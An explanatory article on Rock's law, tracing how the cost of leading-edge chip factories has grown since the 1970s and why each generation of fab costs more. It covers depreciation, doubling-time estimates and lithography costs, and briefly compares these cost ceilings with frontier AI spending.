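# Rock's law: the rising cost of leading-edge chip factories and what it suggests about frontier AI spending

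## What a leading-edge chip factory is and what Rock's law says

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles every four years. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the American chipmaker Intel, credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. Some writers call it "Moore's second law", after Moore's better-known law that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. A new chip factory cost a few million dollars in the early 1970s, while a leading-edge factory now costs more than $20 billion. Very few companies still build them.

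### Fabs, nodes and wafer starts

A fab (short for fabrication plant) makes chips from wafers, which are silicon discs the size of a pizza. Each wafer yields hundreds of chips. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away part of the film to match the pattern, then repeat these steps for dozens of layers. The work is done in a clean room because a single speck of dust is far larger than the parts of a circuit and can ruin it.

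Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a fab with four levels. One is the clean room, which holds more than 1,200 production tools. Fans on the level above keep the air clean and at a steady temperature, and the two levels below house the pumps, transformers, chillers and pipes that serve the tools. According to Intel, a typical fab costs about $10 billion and takes some 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build. The newest kind costs at least twice as much.

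How new a fab is depends on its node, the generation of manufacturing technology it runs. Nodes are named after lengths, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 2 nm, where a nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. Until the mid-1990s, the name matched both the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the spacing between the metal wires, called the half-pitch. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, twice as many transistors fitted on the same silicon. The two dimensions later diverged from each other and from the node name. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, gives the example of Intel's 22 nm node of 2011, which had gates of 26 nm, a wire half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide. A node name is best read as a version number, and "leading edge" means the newest version or two in volume production at a given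 time. In 2021 that was 5 nm. By the end of 2025, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, offered nodes down to 2 nm.

The industry counts a fab's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that begin the process each week or month. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, cautions that not all of these become finished wafers, since some turn out faulty. Plants whose prices are compared can differ greatly in capacity. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, estimated the cost of a plant with 5,000 wafer starts a week, or about 22,000 a month, when the standard wafer was eight inches across. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, took 35,000 a month as the norm for advanced processors, on twelve-inch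 wafers with more than twice the area. The later plant therefore handles between three and four times as much silicon, which explains some of the difference in price.

Varas and colleagues estimated that the plant with 35,000 wafer starts would cost about $20 billion at the 5 nm node, including land, building and equipment. Hunt extended the estimate to $24 billion at 3 nm and $32 billion at 2 nm. BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs* gives a higher figure, $35 billion to $43 billion for a fab completed in 2026, but it covers ten years of running the plant as well as building it.

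Most of the cost of building a chip factory goes to machines, though estimates of the share differ. The news site Quartz cites an analysis that puts it at 70% to 80%, but also reports that machinery takes $11 billion of the $17 billion Samsung has committed to its plant in Taylor, Texas, or about 65%. Varas and colleagues assign only about half to manufacturing equipment and 20% to 40% to construction. Some of this gap is probably due to differences in classification. Air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water systems make up almost two-thirds of the cost of the building, and some analysts may count them as equipment instead.

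An integrated manufacturer, such as Intel, designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. TSMC, for example, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025 and sold none under its own name. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs chips but has no fab, so it pays a foundry to make them.

### The costs of one fab, worked through

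Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings and machines. For example, a fab might have a capex of $20 billion, with $14 billion spent on machines and $6 billion on the building. It might have 35,000 wafer starts a month, or 420,000 a year.

The company pays nearly all of this before it sells a chip. Its accounts, however, spread the cost over the years in which the assets are useful, and the yearly charge is depreciation. The policy in TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* is to write off machinery in equal parts over five years and buildings over 10 to 20. On those rules, with 20 years for the building, the machines in the example cost $2.8 billion a year and the building $0.3 billion, so $3.1 billion in all. If the fab is full, that comes to about $7,400 a wafer. If it is half empty the figure is about $14,800,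 because the charge is the same whether the machines run or stand idle. (After five years the machines drop out of the accounts altogether, which is one reason an old fab can go on making money long after it has left the leading edge.)

Sunk cost is spending that the company cannot recover if the project fails. If a $20 billion factory attracts no customers and the best offer for the site and the used machines is $5 billion, the other $15 billion is sunk. This is a serious risk because a factory opens three to five years after construction begins, so the company has to commit the money long before it knows what demand will be.

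Minimum scale is the smallest size at which a firm can compete at the leading edge and still cover its costs. Suppose a finished wafer sells for $15,000 and requires $5,000 of labour, power and materials. These prices are made up, but $5,000 a wafer comes to $2.1 billion a year for a full fab, close to the top of the range that Varas and colleagues give for running costs. Each wafer then leaves $10,000 towards depreciation, so the company must sell 310,000 wafers a year, or 74% of its capacity, to break even. If it has orders for only 200,000, it loses $1.1 billion a year. This calculation leaves out research, interest and any return to shareholders, which raise the break-even point.

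The company with 200,000 orders could build a smaller fab, but the cost would not fall in proportion. Even a small fab needs at least one of every tool, and developing a node costs the same however many fabs the firm then builds. For DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, Hunt puts the smallest cost-effective fab at 100,000 wafers a month.

### Rock's law beside Moore's law

Written as a formula, Rock's law is

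C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/4)

where C₀ is the cost of a leading-edge fab in some starting year and C(t) is the cost t years later. Since 2^(1/4) is about 1.19, the cost grows by about 19% a year. Ten years of that multiply it by 5.7, twenty years by 32 and forty years by a little over a thousand. No principle of physics or economics fixes the doubling time at four years. It is a line through past prices, and the rise from about $4 million in the early 1970s to about $14 billion in 2015, on Quartz's figures, runs somewhat ahead of it. Those are also dollars of the day, so ordinary inflation accounts for part of the rise, and the formula contains no term for the size of the fab.

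Moore's law has the same form with a shorter doubling time. If N(t) is the number of transistors on a chip, then N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/2). Now suppose that a new fab turns out as many chips as the old one did. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the cost of the fab per transistor:

C(t)/N(t) = (C₀/N₀) × 2^(−t/4)

The capital cost per transistor halves every four years, as fast as the price of the fab doubles. After twenty years, the factory costs 32 times as much, but each chip carries 1,024 times as many transistors, so the capital cost per transistor has fallen to 1/32 of its original level. A chipmaker could therefore spend far more on its next fab and still charge less per transistor than it did for its older chips.

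Gordon Moore pointed out in 1995 that a memory chip with over four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. The price per transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold. Over much of the same period, the price of a single production tool rose from around $12,000 in 1968 to an expected $12 million. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) put the average price of a transistor at about a hundred nano-dollars, or ten million transistors per dollar.

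Moore argued that a chipmaker can't safely save money by skipping a generation. He compared the business to real estate, because the price of finished silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in it, or about $17,500 for a twelve-inch wafer. A firm on an old node gets fewer transistors from each acre, so each transistor costs more, and its chips are also slower. Moore called this combination "competitively catastrophic". That strong claim holds best for processors and memory, where customers pay for density and speed. Many firms make a living from simpler chips on old nodes, but they no longer build the leading-edge factories that Rock's law describes.

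### Three meanings of a spending ceiling

A cost that grows by 19% a year cannot indefinitely grow faster than the money available to pay it. But "the money available" can mean at least three things, which lead to very different conclusions.

The limit can mean what one firm is able to finance. TSMC's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call* reports that the company's operations brought in NT$2.3 trillion in cash in 2025 and that it spent NT$1.3 trillion ($40.9 billion) on capex. That would just pay for two $20 billion fabs, and it left NT$1 trillion for dividends and other uses. A hypothetical chipmaker with $10 billion in revenue that put 40% of it into capex would need five years to save $20 billion, and by then, if Rock's law held, the fab would cost about $48 billion. Spending 40% is a heavy burden, but it is within the 30% to 50% that Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's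 Law* (2025) reports as typical of TSMC. The smaller firm could also borrow, sell shares or find a partner, so its limit depends on what investors believe about its future sales as well as on its cash. Still, it would reach that limit while TSMC was far from its own.

The industry's total revenue also limits how many fabs it can build. Varas and colleagues found that chip companies together spent a little over 20% of their revenue on capex in 2019, which tied them with power utilities as the most capital-intensive sector of the economy. TSMC estimates that worldwide sales of chips other than memory came to $611 billion in 2025. A fifth of that is $122 billion, which would buy about six leading-edge fabs a year if chipmakers bought nothing else, but they buy a great deal else. TSMC expects those sales to grow by about 10% a year through 2030. If the price of a fab grows by 19% a year over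 that period, the number of fabs that a fixed share of revenue can buy halves about every nine years. Chipmakers would still build fabs, but they would build fewer, and probably fewer firms would own them.

Gordon Moore was already worried in 1995 that the chip industry's capital costs were rising far faster than its revenue. He had come to think that finance, more than physics, would set the pace of progress. He doubted that the industry could keep growing as fast as its costs, because of the third kind of ceiling, the share of world output that any one industry can take. Chip sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. Moore extended the trend and got 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and everything by the middle of the century, a deliberately absurd result. A share much over 1% would have surprised him, since by his reckoning even the car industry had never come close to that. He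 was right that growth would slow. TSMC's $611 billion is only around half a percent of world output, and memory chips would not add enough to bring the total to 1%.

The companies that train the most capable AI models also face costs that rise steeply from one generation to the next. Will those costs stop growing when they reach the limit of what the whole economy can pay, or will they keep growing while fewer and fewer developers can afford them?

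## How the cost of a leading-edge fab has grown since the 1970s

The cost of a leading-edge chip factory has doubled roughly every four years on average since 1971, as Rock's law predicts, but that rate fits almost no part of the period. Costs doubled about every two and a half years from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, then stalled for most of a decade. They have since risen again, but from 1995 to today they have grown much more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Much of that growth also comes from inflation and from plants that process more silicon.

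### How the law got its name

Arthur Rock saw the cost of chipmaking as a financier. According to Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), he helped find work in the late 1950s for the managers who had walked out on the transistor pioneer William Shockley, and a decade later he helped some of them set up Intel.

VLSI Research, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, first charted the average cost of a fab in the 1980s. In *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, its analyst Hutcheson (2006) writes that Hartwig Ruell of Siemens called the trend "Hutcheson's Law" in 1989, Ken Thompson of Intel called it "Rock's Law" in 1994, and *Business Week* called it "Moore's 2nd Law" in 1996. Hutcheson has an obvious interest in the first name, but his dates are specific, and they place the name "Rock's Law" a year before Gordon Moore's 1995 paper on the subject.

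That paper was a talk to lithography engineers, who design the machines that print circuits. Moore told them that rising cost now worried him more than any technical obstacle, and called it "another exponential". He plotted the price of their machines and the cost of a whole plant, but gave no doubling time for either. The four-year figure comes from Rock, who may have been describing only the cost of the tools used in a fab. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 article in which the journalist Philip Ross wrote that Rock had noticed the cost of semiconductor *tools* doubling every four years. Ross then applied that rate to fabs.

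Other estimates of the doubling time range from three to six years, so four years was never an agreed measurement. VLSI Research used its chart to argue that fab costs double every two nodes, but how long that takes depends on how one counts nodes. The economist Kenneth Flamm finds that a new node arrived roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, which would make the doubling time six years. Hutcheson's own list of line widths has a new entry about every 2.3 years, which would make it a little under five. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson wrote in 2004 that the cost of a fab was doubling every three years. A 1997 industry estimate, cited in an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, was growth of 20% a year, or a doubling every 3.8 years.

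### The price of a machine and the price of a fab

Moore put the price of a single production tool at $12,000 in 1968 and $12 million around 1997. The IET makes a common mistake about Rock's law by reporting these figures as the cost of fitting out a whole fab, an increase it says Rock noticed in the late 1990s.

No complete fab of the period was anywhere near that cheap. Hutcheson puts the average at $3 million in 1966, which is 250 times $12,000, and at $1.4 billion in 1997, more than a hundred times $12 million. The mistaken version doesn't even obey the law it is supposed to illustrate. A thousandfold rise in 29 years is a doubling every 2.9 years. At one doubling every four years, $12,000 would have grown to only about $1.8 million. (If Ross is right that Rock was talking about tools, the confusion may be as old as the law.)

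### Fab costs from 1971 to 2026

Sources put the cost of a fab in the early 1970s at about $4 million or about $31 million, and the two figures differ only because of inflation. Hutcheson's average for 1971 is $4 million in that year's dollars. The $31 million in Nenni's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab* is $4 million from around 1970 converted to 2024 dollars, as American consumer prices rose almost eightfold over that period. Comparing the $31 million with a later price that hasn't been adjusted for inflation makes the growth look almost eight times smaller than it was. The prices in the table below are all unadjusted.

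Moore's 1995 estimates are especially useful for the middle of the period because they keep the number of wafers fixed. He used the rising price of machines and the growing number of layers on a chip to estimate the cost of a plant for 5,000 wafers a week at each generation, from 10 microns (10,000 nm) down to a projected 0.18. Companies were already building plants for the 0.25-micron generation while the process was still in development, and those plants would cost more than $2 billion each. Moore expected construction of the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998.

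Later prices come mostly from company announcements. Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production* reproduces several from the trade press of the 2000s. For the newest plants, the source is *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group. It puts TSMC's original plan for three fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, at $65 billion, or just under $22 billion each. The Toshiba entry comes from Hutcheson (2010), in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, a newsletter discussed below.

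| Year | Plant and source | Node | Wafer starts a month (wafer size) | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Industry average, Hutcheson | 10 microns | 4,000 (76 mm) | $4 million | Building and equipment |
| 1980 | Industry average, Hutcheson | 3 microns | 11,000 (102 mm) | $25 million | Building and equipment |
| 1985 | Industry average, Hutcheson | 1.5 microns | 22,000 (125 mm) | $100 million | Building and equipment |
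| 1988 | Industry average, Hutcheson | 1 micron | 22,000 (150 mm) | $300 million | Building and equipment |
| 1995 | Industry average, Hutcheson | 0.35 micron | 20,000 (200 mm) | $1.2 billion | Building and equipment |
| 1995 | Plants under construction, Moore | 0.25 micron | About 22,000 (200 mm) | Over $2 billion | Plant and equipment |
| 1998 | Several new fabs, EmbeddedRelated | Not given | Not given | About $1.5 billion each | Construction cost |
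| 2004 | Forecast average, Hutcheson | 90 nm | 40,000 (300 mm) | $3.0 billion | Building and equipment |
| 2005 | Intel Fab 32, Arizona, Kiel University | 45 nm | Not given (300 mm) | $3.0 billion | Announced cost of the project |
| 2010 | Toshiba flash memory fab, Hutcheson | Not given | 240,000 | $8.5 billion | Not given |
| 2012 | TSMC Fab 15, Taiwan, *Slowing Moore's Law* | Not given | Not given | Over $9.3 billion | Estimate for the whole site |
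| 2018 | TSMC fab in Tainan, EmbeddedRelated | 3 nm | Not given | $19.5 billion | Reported cost of the project |
| 2020 | Model processor fab, Varas and colleagues | 5 nm | 35,000 (300 mm) | $20 billion | Land, building and equipment |
| 2022 | Projection from the same model, Hunt | 2 nm | 35,000 (300 mm) | $32 billion | Land, building and equipment |
| 2024 | TSMC's original Arizona plan, ICLE | Several | Not given | $65 billion for three | Announced investment |
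| 2026 | Fab completed in that year, BCG | Not given | Not given | $35–43 billion | Construction and ten years of running costs |

Small differences between these rows are not very meaningful. Announced costs change over time, as with Intel's Fab 32, which had gone from $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion by 2011. Estimates for the same year also differ. In 2003, VLSI Research put the cost of a fab at $2 billion, while a trade-press headline described the cost of leading-edge plants as rising to $4 billion. It is also often unclear how many fabs a sum covers. Samsung's project in Taylor, Texas, has been reported at both $17 billion and $37 billion. The table leaves out two Intel fabs in Arizona because ICLE gives about $20 billion for each, but Intel announced that sum in 2021 for the pair.

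Still, the rough cost of a new leading-edge fab is fairly clear. An executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, recently said many new ones cost more than $20 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest. That figure is consistent with TSMC's Arizona plan and the 5 nm estimate.

### How long the cost took to double

If a fab costs C₁ in year t₁ and C₂ in year t₂, the doubling time T is the number of years divided by the number of doublings:

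T = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(C₂/C₁)

The cost of a leading-edge fab rose 500-fold between 1971 and 1995, from $4 million to $2 billion. That is almost exactly nine doublings in 24 years, or one every 2.7 years (2.6 if the $4 million is dated to 1972). The cost then rose tenfold to about $20 billion in 2026, which is 3.3 doublings in 31 years, or one every nine years and a little over.

The second result depends on the endpoint. The $20 billion estimate for a 5 nm fab dates from 2020, and a tenfold rise between 1995 and then means the cost doubled every 7.5 years. Hunt's figure of $32 billion for a 2 nm plant, with 2026 as the endpoint, gives 7.8 years. The doubling time since 1995 is therefore somewhere between 7.5 and nine years, much longer than the four years of Rock's law. If the cost had doubled every four years from $2 billion in 1995, a fab would now cost about $430 billion, more than ten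 times TSMC's total capital spending in 2025.

The cost of a leading-edge fab rose 5,000-fold from $4 million in 1971 to $20 billion in 2026, doubling every 4.5 years on average. Using $32 billion as the 2026 figure gives a doubling time of 4.2 years. Rock's law therefore fits the 55-year period quite well, but only because costs grew much faster than it predicts at first and much more slowly later.

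The slowdown remains when Moore's 1995 figure, which is for the newest plants, is replaced with Hutcheson's industry average for that year, $1.2 billion, so it is not an artefact of switching sources. Hutcheson's 1971 figure is also an industry average, and on this basis the cost doubled every 2.9 years from 1971 to 1995 and every 6.2 years from 1995 to 2020.

Hutcheson's yearly figures are more irregular than two straight lines. The average cost tripled between 1966 and 1977, then rose more than 130-fold by 1994, doubling every 2.4 years. It then stopped rising. The average was $1.2 billion in 1994, $1.1 billion in 2000 and $680 million in 2002. The last drop probably reflects which plants companies chose to finish in a slump more than the price of any given plant, because chip sales had shrunk by about a third in 2001. The forecast average for 2003, when the industry moved to 300 mm wafers,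 was $2.5 billion. VLSI Research had predicted a plateau in the early 1990s, and Hutcheson noted that "Moore's Second Law" became famous just as it was ceasing to hold.

Moore's forecast of a $3 billion plant by 1998 therefore looks premature. The 1998 fabs in the table cost about half that, and Intel did not announce its $3.0 billion Fab 32 until July 2005. In 2003, Ross likewise argued that costs had risen more slowly than Rock's law predicted. He calculated that under the law a fab should have cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003, but VLSI Research estimated the cost at $2 billion on both dates.

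Growth picked up again after the plateau. Between the announcement of Fab 32 and the reports of TSMC's 3 nm plant in December 2018, the cost of a leading-edge fab rose from $3.0 billion to $19.5 billion, doubling about every five years. Extrapolating from the plateau will therefore give too low a number, although extrapolating from the 1980s gave one that was far too high.

### Inflation, capacity and wafer area

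Inflation and bigger plants make the rise in price look steeper than the rise in what chipmakers pay for a given amount of capacity.

Three plants are documented in enough detail for a fair comparison: the $4 million average fab of 1971, Moore's $2 billion plant of 1995, and the $20 billion plant of 2020. US consumer prices rose about 3.8-fold from 1971 to 1995 and by another 70% from 1995 to 2020. Monthly wafer starts rose from 4,000 to about 22,000 and then to 35,000. Wafer diameter grew from 76 mm to 200 mm and then to 300 mm, which multiplied the area of a wafer by 6.9 and then by 2.25.

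Wafer area matters because chipmakers sell chips, and a larger wafer holds more of them. The move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers roughly doubled the number of chips on each wafer, while operating costs rose by much less, according to New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies*. Chips from the larger wafer cost about 30% less on average.

Applying these adjustments one on top of another gives the following doubling times.

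| Measure of cost | 1971 to 1995 | 1995 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the plant | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| Price after inflation | 3.4 years | 9.8 years |
| Price after inflation, per wafer start | 5.2 years | 13 years |
| Price after inflation, per unit of wafer area | 13 years | 36 years |

On every measure, adjusted or not, the cost took between two and a half and three times as long to double after 1995 as before it. But the adjustments make the increases much smaller. After inflation, the plant needed for a given area of silicon cost 3.5 times as much in 1995 as in 1971, and 1.6 times as much in 2020 as in 1995. Without the adjustments, the increases were 500-fold and tenfold.

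Scale and inflation explain most of the tenfold rise in fab prices between 1995 and 2020. The rise breaks down into a factor of 1.7 for inflation, 1.6 for extra wafer starts, 2.25 for larger wafers and 1.6 for everything else, including any cost of greater precision. (The last factor would be about 2.6 if one used Hunt's projection for 2 nm instead of the 5 nm plant.) This makes it hard to accept ICLE's claim that today's fab prices "are not scale or inflation artifacts" but the cost of working at nearly atomic precision, though ICLE is right that scale and inflation don't explain the whole rise.

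The 36-year figure is uncertain because consumer prices may be a poor guide to the price of machines and clean rooms, and because the 1971 plant is an average while the other two are at the leading edge. Better data might well move the figure up or down by a decade, but would be unlikely to bring it close to four years.

### Hutcheson's objection

Hutcheson thought ever-rising fab costs were a myth. In February 2010 a reader asked him about a prediction, made at a leading chip-design conference, that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. Hutcheson replied that fab costs, measured by depreciation per wafer, had been flat for 20 years. His example was Toshiba's new flash memory plant, which cost $8.5 billion but could start 240,000 wafers a month. A plant scaled down to 100,000 wafers a month, the standard for a large memory fab, would cost $3.5 billion, which was what companies had been paying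 for ten years. This comparison didn't account for larger wafers, and he added that depreciation per unit of area had fallen.

VLSI Research had been making this case since about 2003, when an issue paper, TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003), set out the depreciation of a fab per wafer, per square centimetre and per transistor. Hutcheson blamed academics for the persistence of the myth. Peer reviewers judge the ideas in a paper, he complained, and rarely check the cost data, so a bad number gains authority each time someone cites it. Good data is expensive, and academics rarely have it. (His firm sold such data, so he wasn't a neutral party.)

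If the rules for writing off machines stay the same, depreciation per wafer moves with the price of the plant divided by its monthly wafer starts. On Hutcheson's averages, that ratio was $32,500 in 1991, $62,000 in 1995, $34,000 in 2002 and a forecast $75,000 in 2004. For the Toshiba plant, it was $35,000. These figures vary by a factor of two but have no obvious trend, so "flat for 20 years" is a reasonable description. By his 2004 forecast, a fab cost about the same per unit of wafer area, after inflation, as it had in 1971.

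In the same series, fab cost per monthly wafer start was $1,000 in 1971 and rose more than thirtyfold in the 20 years before Hutcheson's flat period began. Larger wafers and inflation explain a good part of that increase. Larger plants can't explain it, because the cost is already divided by the number of wafers.

Nor does it seem to have held since. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the most advanced way of printing circuits, entered volume production around 2019. No successor to Hutcheson's series seems to be public, but the estimates from Varas and colleagues and from Hunt allow a rough version of the same test:

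| Plant | Price per monthly wafer start | Depreciation per wafer at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba flash memory, 2010 | $35,000 | About $460 |
| Processor fab, 5 nm | $571,000 | About $7,400 |
| Processor fab, 3 nm | $686,000 | About $8,900 |
| Processor fab, 2 nm | $914,000 | About $11,800 |

The last column uses the same split between machines and building, and the same write-off periods, as the earlier example of a $20 billion fab. The sixteenfold jump from Toshiba's plant to the 5 nm one exaggerates the change over time, since memory and processors need different equipment. Comparing 5 nm with 2 nm is better because the product and the number of wafers stay the same, and the cost per wafer still rises by 60%. Hunt's figures are projections, but a chipmaker's own estimates also show costs rising. In 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries, a large American foundry, expected a fab to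 cost $10 billion to $12 billion at 7 nm and $14 billion to $18 billion at 5 nm.

According to BCG, plants now cost more for the same output because newer chips have more layers, and more complex ones, so a fab needs more machines and floor space to finish as many wafers as before. Moore had a similar worry in 1995, when he thought chipmakers had nearly run out of ways to offset more expensive machines by using them more efficiently. He was too pessimistic about the next few years. Hutcheson told Ross that fabs had raised their yield in the 1980s and then their throughput in the 1990s, from about 20 wafers an hour to 40 or 50. Gains like these can hold the cost of a wafer steady while machine prices climb, but they have not been enough at the newest nodes.

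Hutcheson wrote that "the sun will burn out before we hit" a $100 billion fab, unless someone chose to build a plant that big. *Slowing Moore's Law*, by contrast, describes one as possible in the 2020s or 2030s, after adjusting for inflation. If costs keep rising at the pace since 1995, a plant of ordinary size would reach $100 billion, in dollars of the day, between the late 2030s and the late 2040s, which is later than the alarmed predictions of 2010 implied.

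### Why a flat cost per wafer did not keep the entry price down

Even if Hutcheson was entirely right about the years from 1990 to 2010, the cost of entering the business would still have risen, because a new company could not buy capacity one wafer at a time.

Between 1995 and 2004, his average price per monthly wafer start rose by only a fifth, from $62,000 to $75,000, which is less than inflation. But the typical plant grew from 20,000 wafer starts a month to 40,000, so its price rose from $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion. The wafers were also 2.25 times as large, so the owner of the 2004 plant had to sell four and a half times as much silicon to keep it full. This was a good bargain for a company with plenty of orders, but a company whose sales had only doubled would have left more than half of the plant's capacity unused.

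Faster machines also raise the minimum cost of a fab. If a machine that prints 50 wafers an hour costs two and a half times as much as one that prints 20, the cost per wafer is the same. But a company can't buy part of a machine, so the smallest plant that keeps its machines busy becomes two and a half times as large, and the company has to raise two and a half times as much money before it sells anything.

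Cost per wafer shows whether an established chipmaker's products are getting more expensive to make, and for 20 years they were not. But a smaller company may be unable to afford a fab at all, which depends on the price of the whole factory. Ross wrote in 2003 that a $100 billion fab would make economic sense if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion rival. But someone would first have to raise the $100 billion, and he thought that might take a coalition of companies, or of continents.

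## Why each generation of chip factory costs more

Chip factories get more expensive because each new node requires more processing steps per wafer, and therefore more machines, and because the machines that print the circuits cost far more than their predecessors. Larger wafers and faster machines offset part of the increase. For decades, the extra transistors on each wafer more than made up for the remaining increase, but at the newest nodes they barely do.

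### What the money buys

A rough formula for the cost of a fab, added up over every type of machine, is

cost of fab = (price of machine × number of machines) + building and services

and the number of machines of one type is roughly

wafer starts × passes per wafer ÷ wafers each machine can handle

where a pass is one trip of a wafer through that type of machine, and the wafer numbers cover the same month.

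In a fab costing just over $20 billion, the building and its services account for $4 billion to $6 billion, according to figures from the fab builder Exyte reported in Semiconductor Digest. The other $15 billion or so buys about 2,000 machines, at an average of $7.5 million each. A few types cost much more, such as the EUV scanner, which prints the finest patterns and costs about $183 million according to Quartz. Quartz also attributes about 20% of a plant's cost to lithography, and 40% to 50% of equipment spending to the machines that deposit films and etch them away. For this fab, that would be about $4 billion for lithography and $6 billion to $7.5 billion for deposition and etching. The deposition and etching machines are cheaper than the scanners but take more of the budget because a fab needs so many of them.

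A fab that doubles its lithography passes per wafer needs twice as many scanners to make the same number of wafers. *Semiconductor Math*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, cites a 2018 rule of thumb from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's EUV scanners. One scanner can print a single layer for a fab that starts about 45,000 wafers a month. If a fab starts 35,000 wafers a month and prints ten layers with EUV, one pass each, it needs 350,000 passes a month. Dividing by 45,000 gives 7.8, so the fab needs eight scanners, which cost about $1.5 billion. With two passes per layer, it needs 700,000 passes and 16 scanners, which cost $2.9 billion.

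The second case is close to what the same blog expects at 2 nm, which is 20 to 22 EUV layers. But scanners have also become faster. They processed 125 wafers an hour in volume production in 2018, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the current model processes 230, according to Live in the Future. If a scanner's monthly capacity has risen in proportion, the fab needs nine scanners instead of 16. The blog assumes a smaller gain, so the fab would need 12 or 13.

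### The price of a lithography machine

By Moore's figures, the price of a lithography machine rose from $12,000 in 1968 to about $12 million in the late 1990s. EUV raised it above $100 million. High-NA EUV, the newest form, uses wider optics to print finer lines. Its scanners cost about $380 million according to Quartz, or $400 million according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. From 1997 to 2026 the price doubled about every 5.7 years, half as fast as between 1968 and 1997.

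Moore complained that, despite the extra money, a machine processed hardly any more wafers an hour than in 1968. Wafers had grown from two inches across to eight, so the machine covered 16 times as much silicon an hour, but its price had risen a thousandfold, making it about 60 times as expensive per unit of silicon. Chipmakers paid because patterns had shrunk from 10 microns to 0.25, which fits 1,600 times as many transistors into the same area. The machine had therefore become about 25 times cheaper per transistor, ignoring the extra layers.

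Printing finer patterns tends to be slower. In the 1960s a machine pressed a mask, the plate that carries the pattern, against the wafer and exposed the whole wafer at once. A lens sharp enough for finer patterns covers only a small area, so later machines print the wafer one area at a time, and a larger wafer takes more exposures.

Scanners have become much more productive since Moore's talk. By the end of the 1990s they handled 40 or 50 wafers an hour. A current EUV scanner handles 230, each with 2.25 times the area, so it covers 10 to 13 times as much silicon. Its price is about 15 times Moore's $12 million by Quartz's figure, or 25 times by Live in the Future's figure of $300 million. The machine cost of covering a given area once has therefore risen by about 20% to 140%, far less than the sixtyfold rise before 1997.

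EUV scanners are expensive partly because almost every material absorbs their light, so ordinary lamps and lenses are useless. The machine makes its light by firing laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin in a near-vacuum, 60,000 times a second, and directs it with mirrors made of more than 100 layers. ASML's 2010 prototype produced one watt of EUV light, and the company needed eight more years to reach the 250 watts required for volume production. In 2025 it demonstrated 1,000 watts, which should eventually allow faster printing.

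Few customers share the cost of developing ASML's chipmaking machines. Quartz reports that the company sold only 44 EUV systems in 2024. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, equal to 19% of its revenue from selling machines, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

### More steps for every wafer

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

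half-pitch = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.3. The best scanners before EUV used 193 nm light with an NA of 1.35, which limited them to a half-pitch of about 40 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an ordinary EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, can reach 13 nm. High-NA EUV scanners have an NA of 0.55 and can reach 8 nm.

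Chipmakers needed patterns finer than 40 nm years before EUV was ready, so they used double patterning. This splits one dense pattern into two sparser ones on separate masks and prints them one after the other. According to New Electronics, a fab must then either accept half as many wafers from that stage or buy twice as many scanners. Double patterning was still cheaper than EUV at 20 nm, because EUV machines of the time processed less than a tenth as many wafers as ordinary scanners.

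At finer nodes, some layers needed three or four rounds of patterning. Each round requires its own deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, which add costs well beyond those of the scanners. One EUV exposure can replace several rounds, so an EUV machine can save money despite its high price.

Chips also have more layers of wiring than they used to. Before the early 1990s only two or three were feasible, because each layer left a bumpier surface for the next. Polishing every layer flat made more than ten possible. Going from three layers to ten more than triples the rounds of deposition, printing, etching and polishing needed for the wiring, which raises the factory's cost even if no machine's price changes.

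The transistor has become harder to build. It used to be flat, with the gate on top of the silicon. The next design used a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. At the newest nodes, the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. To make that stack, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches out the silicon-germanium, and coats the gaps with films a few atoms thick. Most of the extra work goes to deposition and etching machines, but more complex transistors will also need more of the finest printing, according to a joint announcement by TSMC and ASML (2026).

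More machines need more clean-room space and more of the services that support it. Each machine has an average of 50 process and utility connections, according to Exyte. Quartz reports that the most advanced plants allow no more than ten particles per cubic metre of air, and that their machines stand on foundations separate from the rest of the building because slight vibrations can ruin a wafer. A large plant can draw 100 megawatts of electricity.

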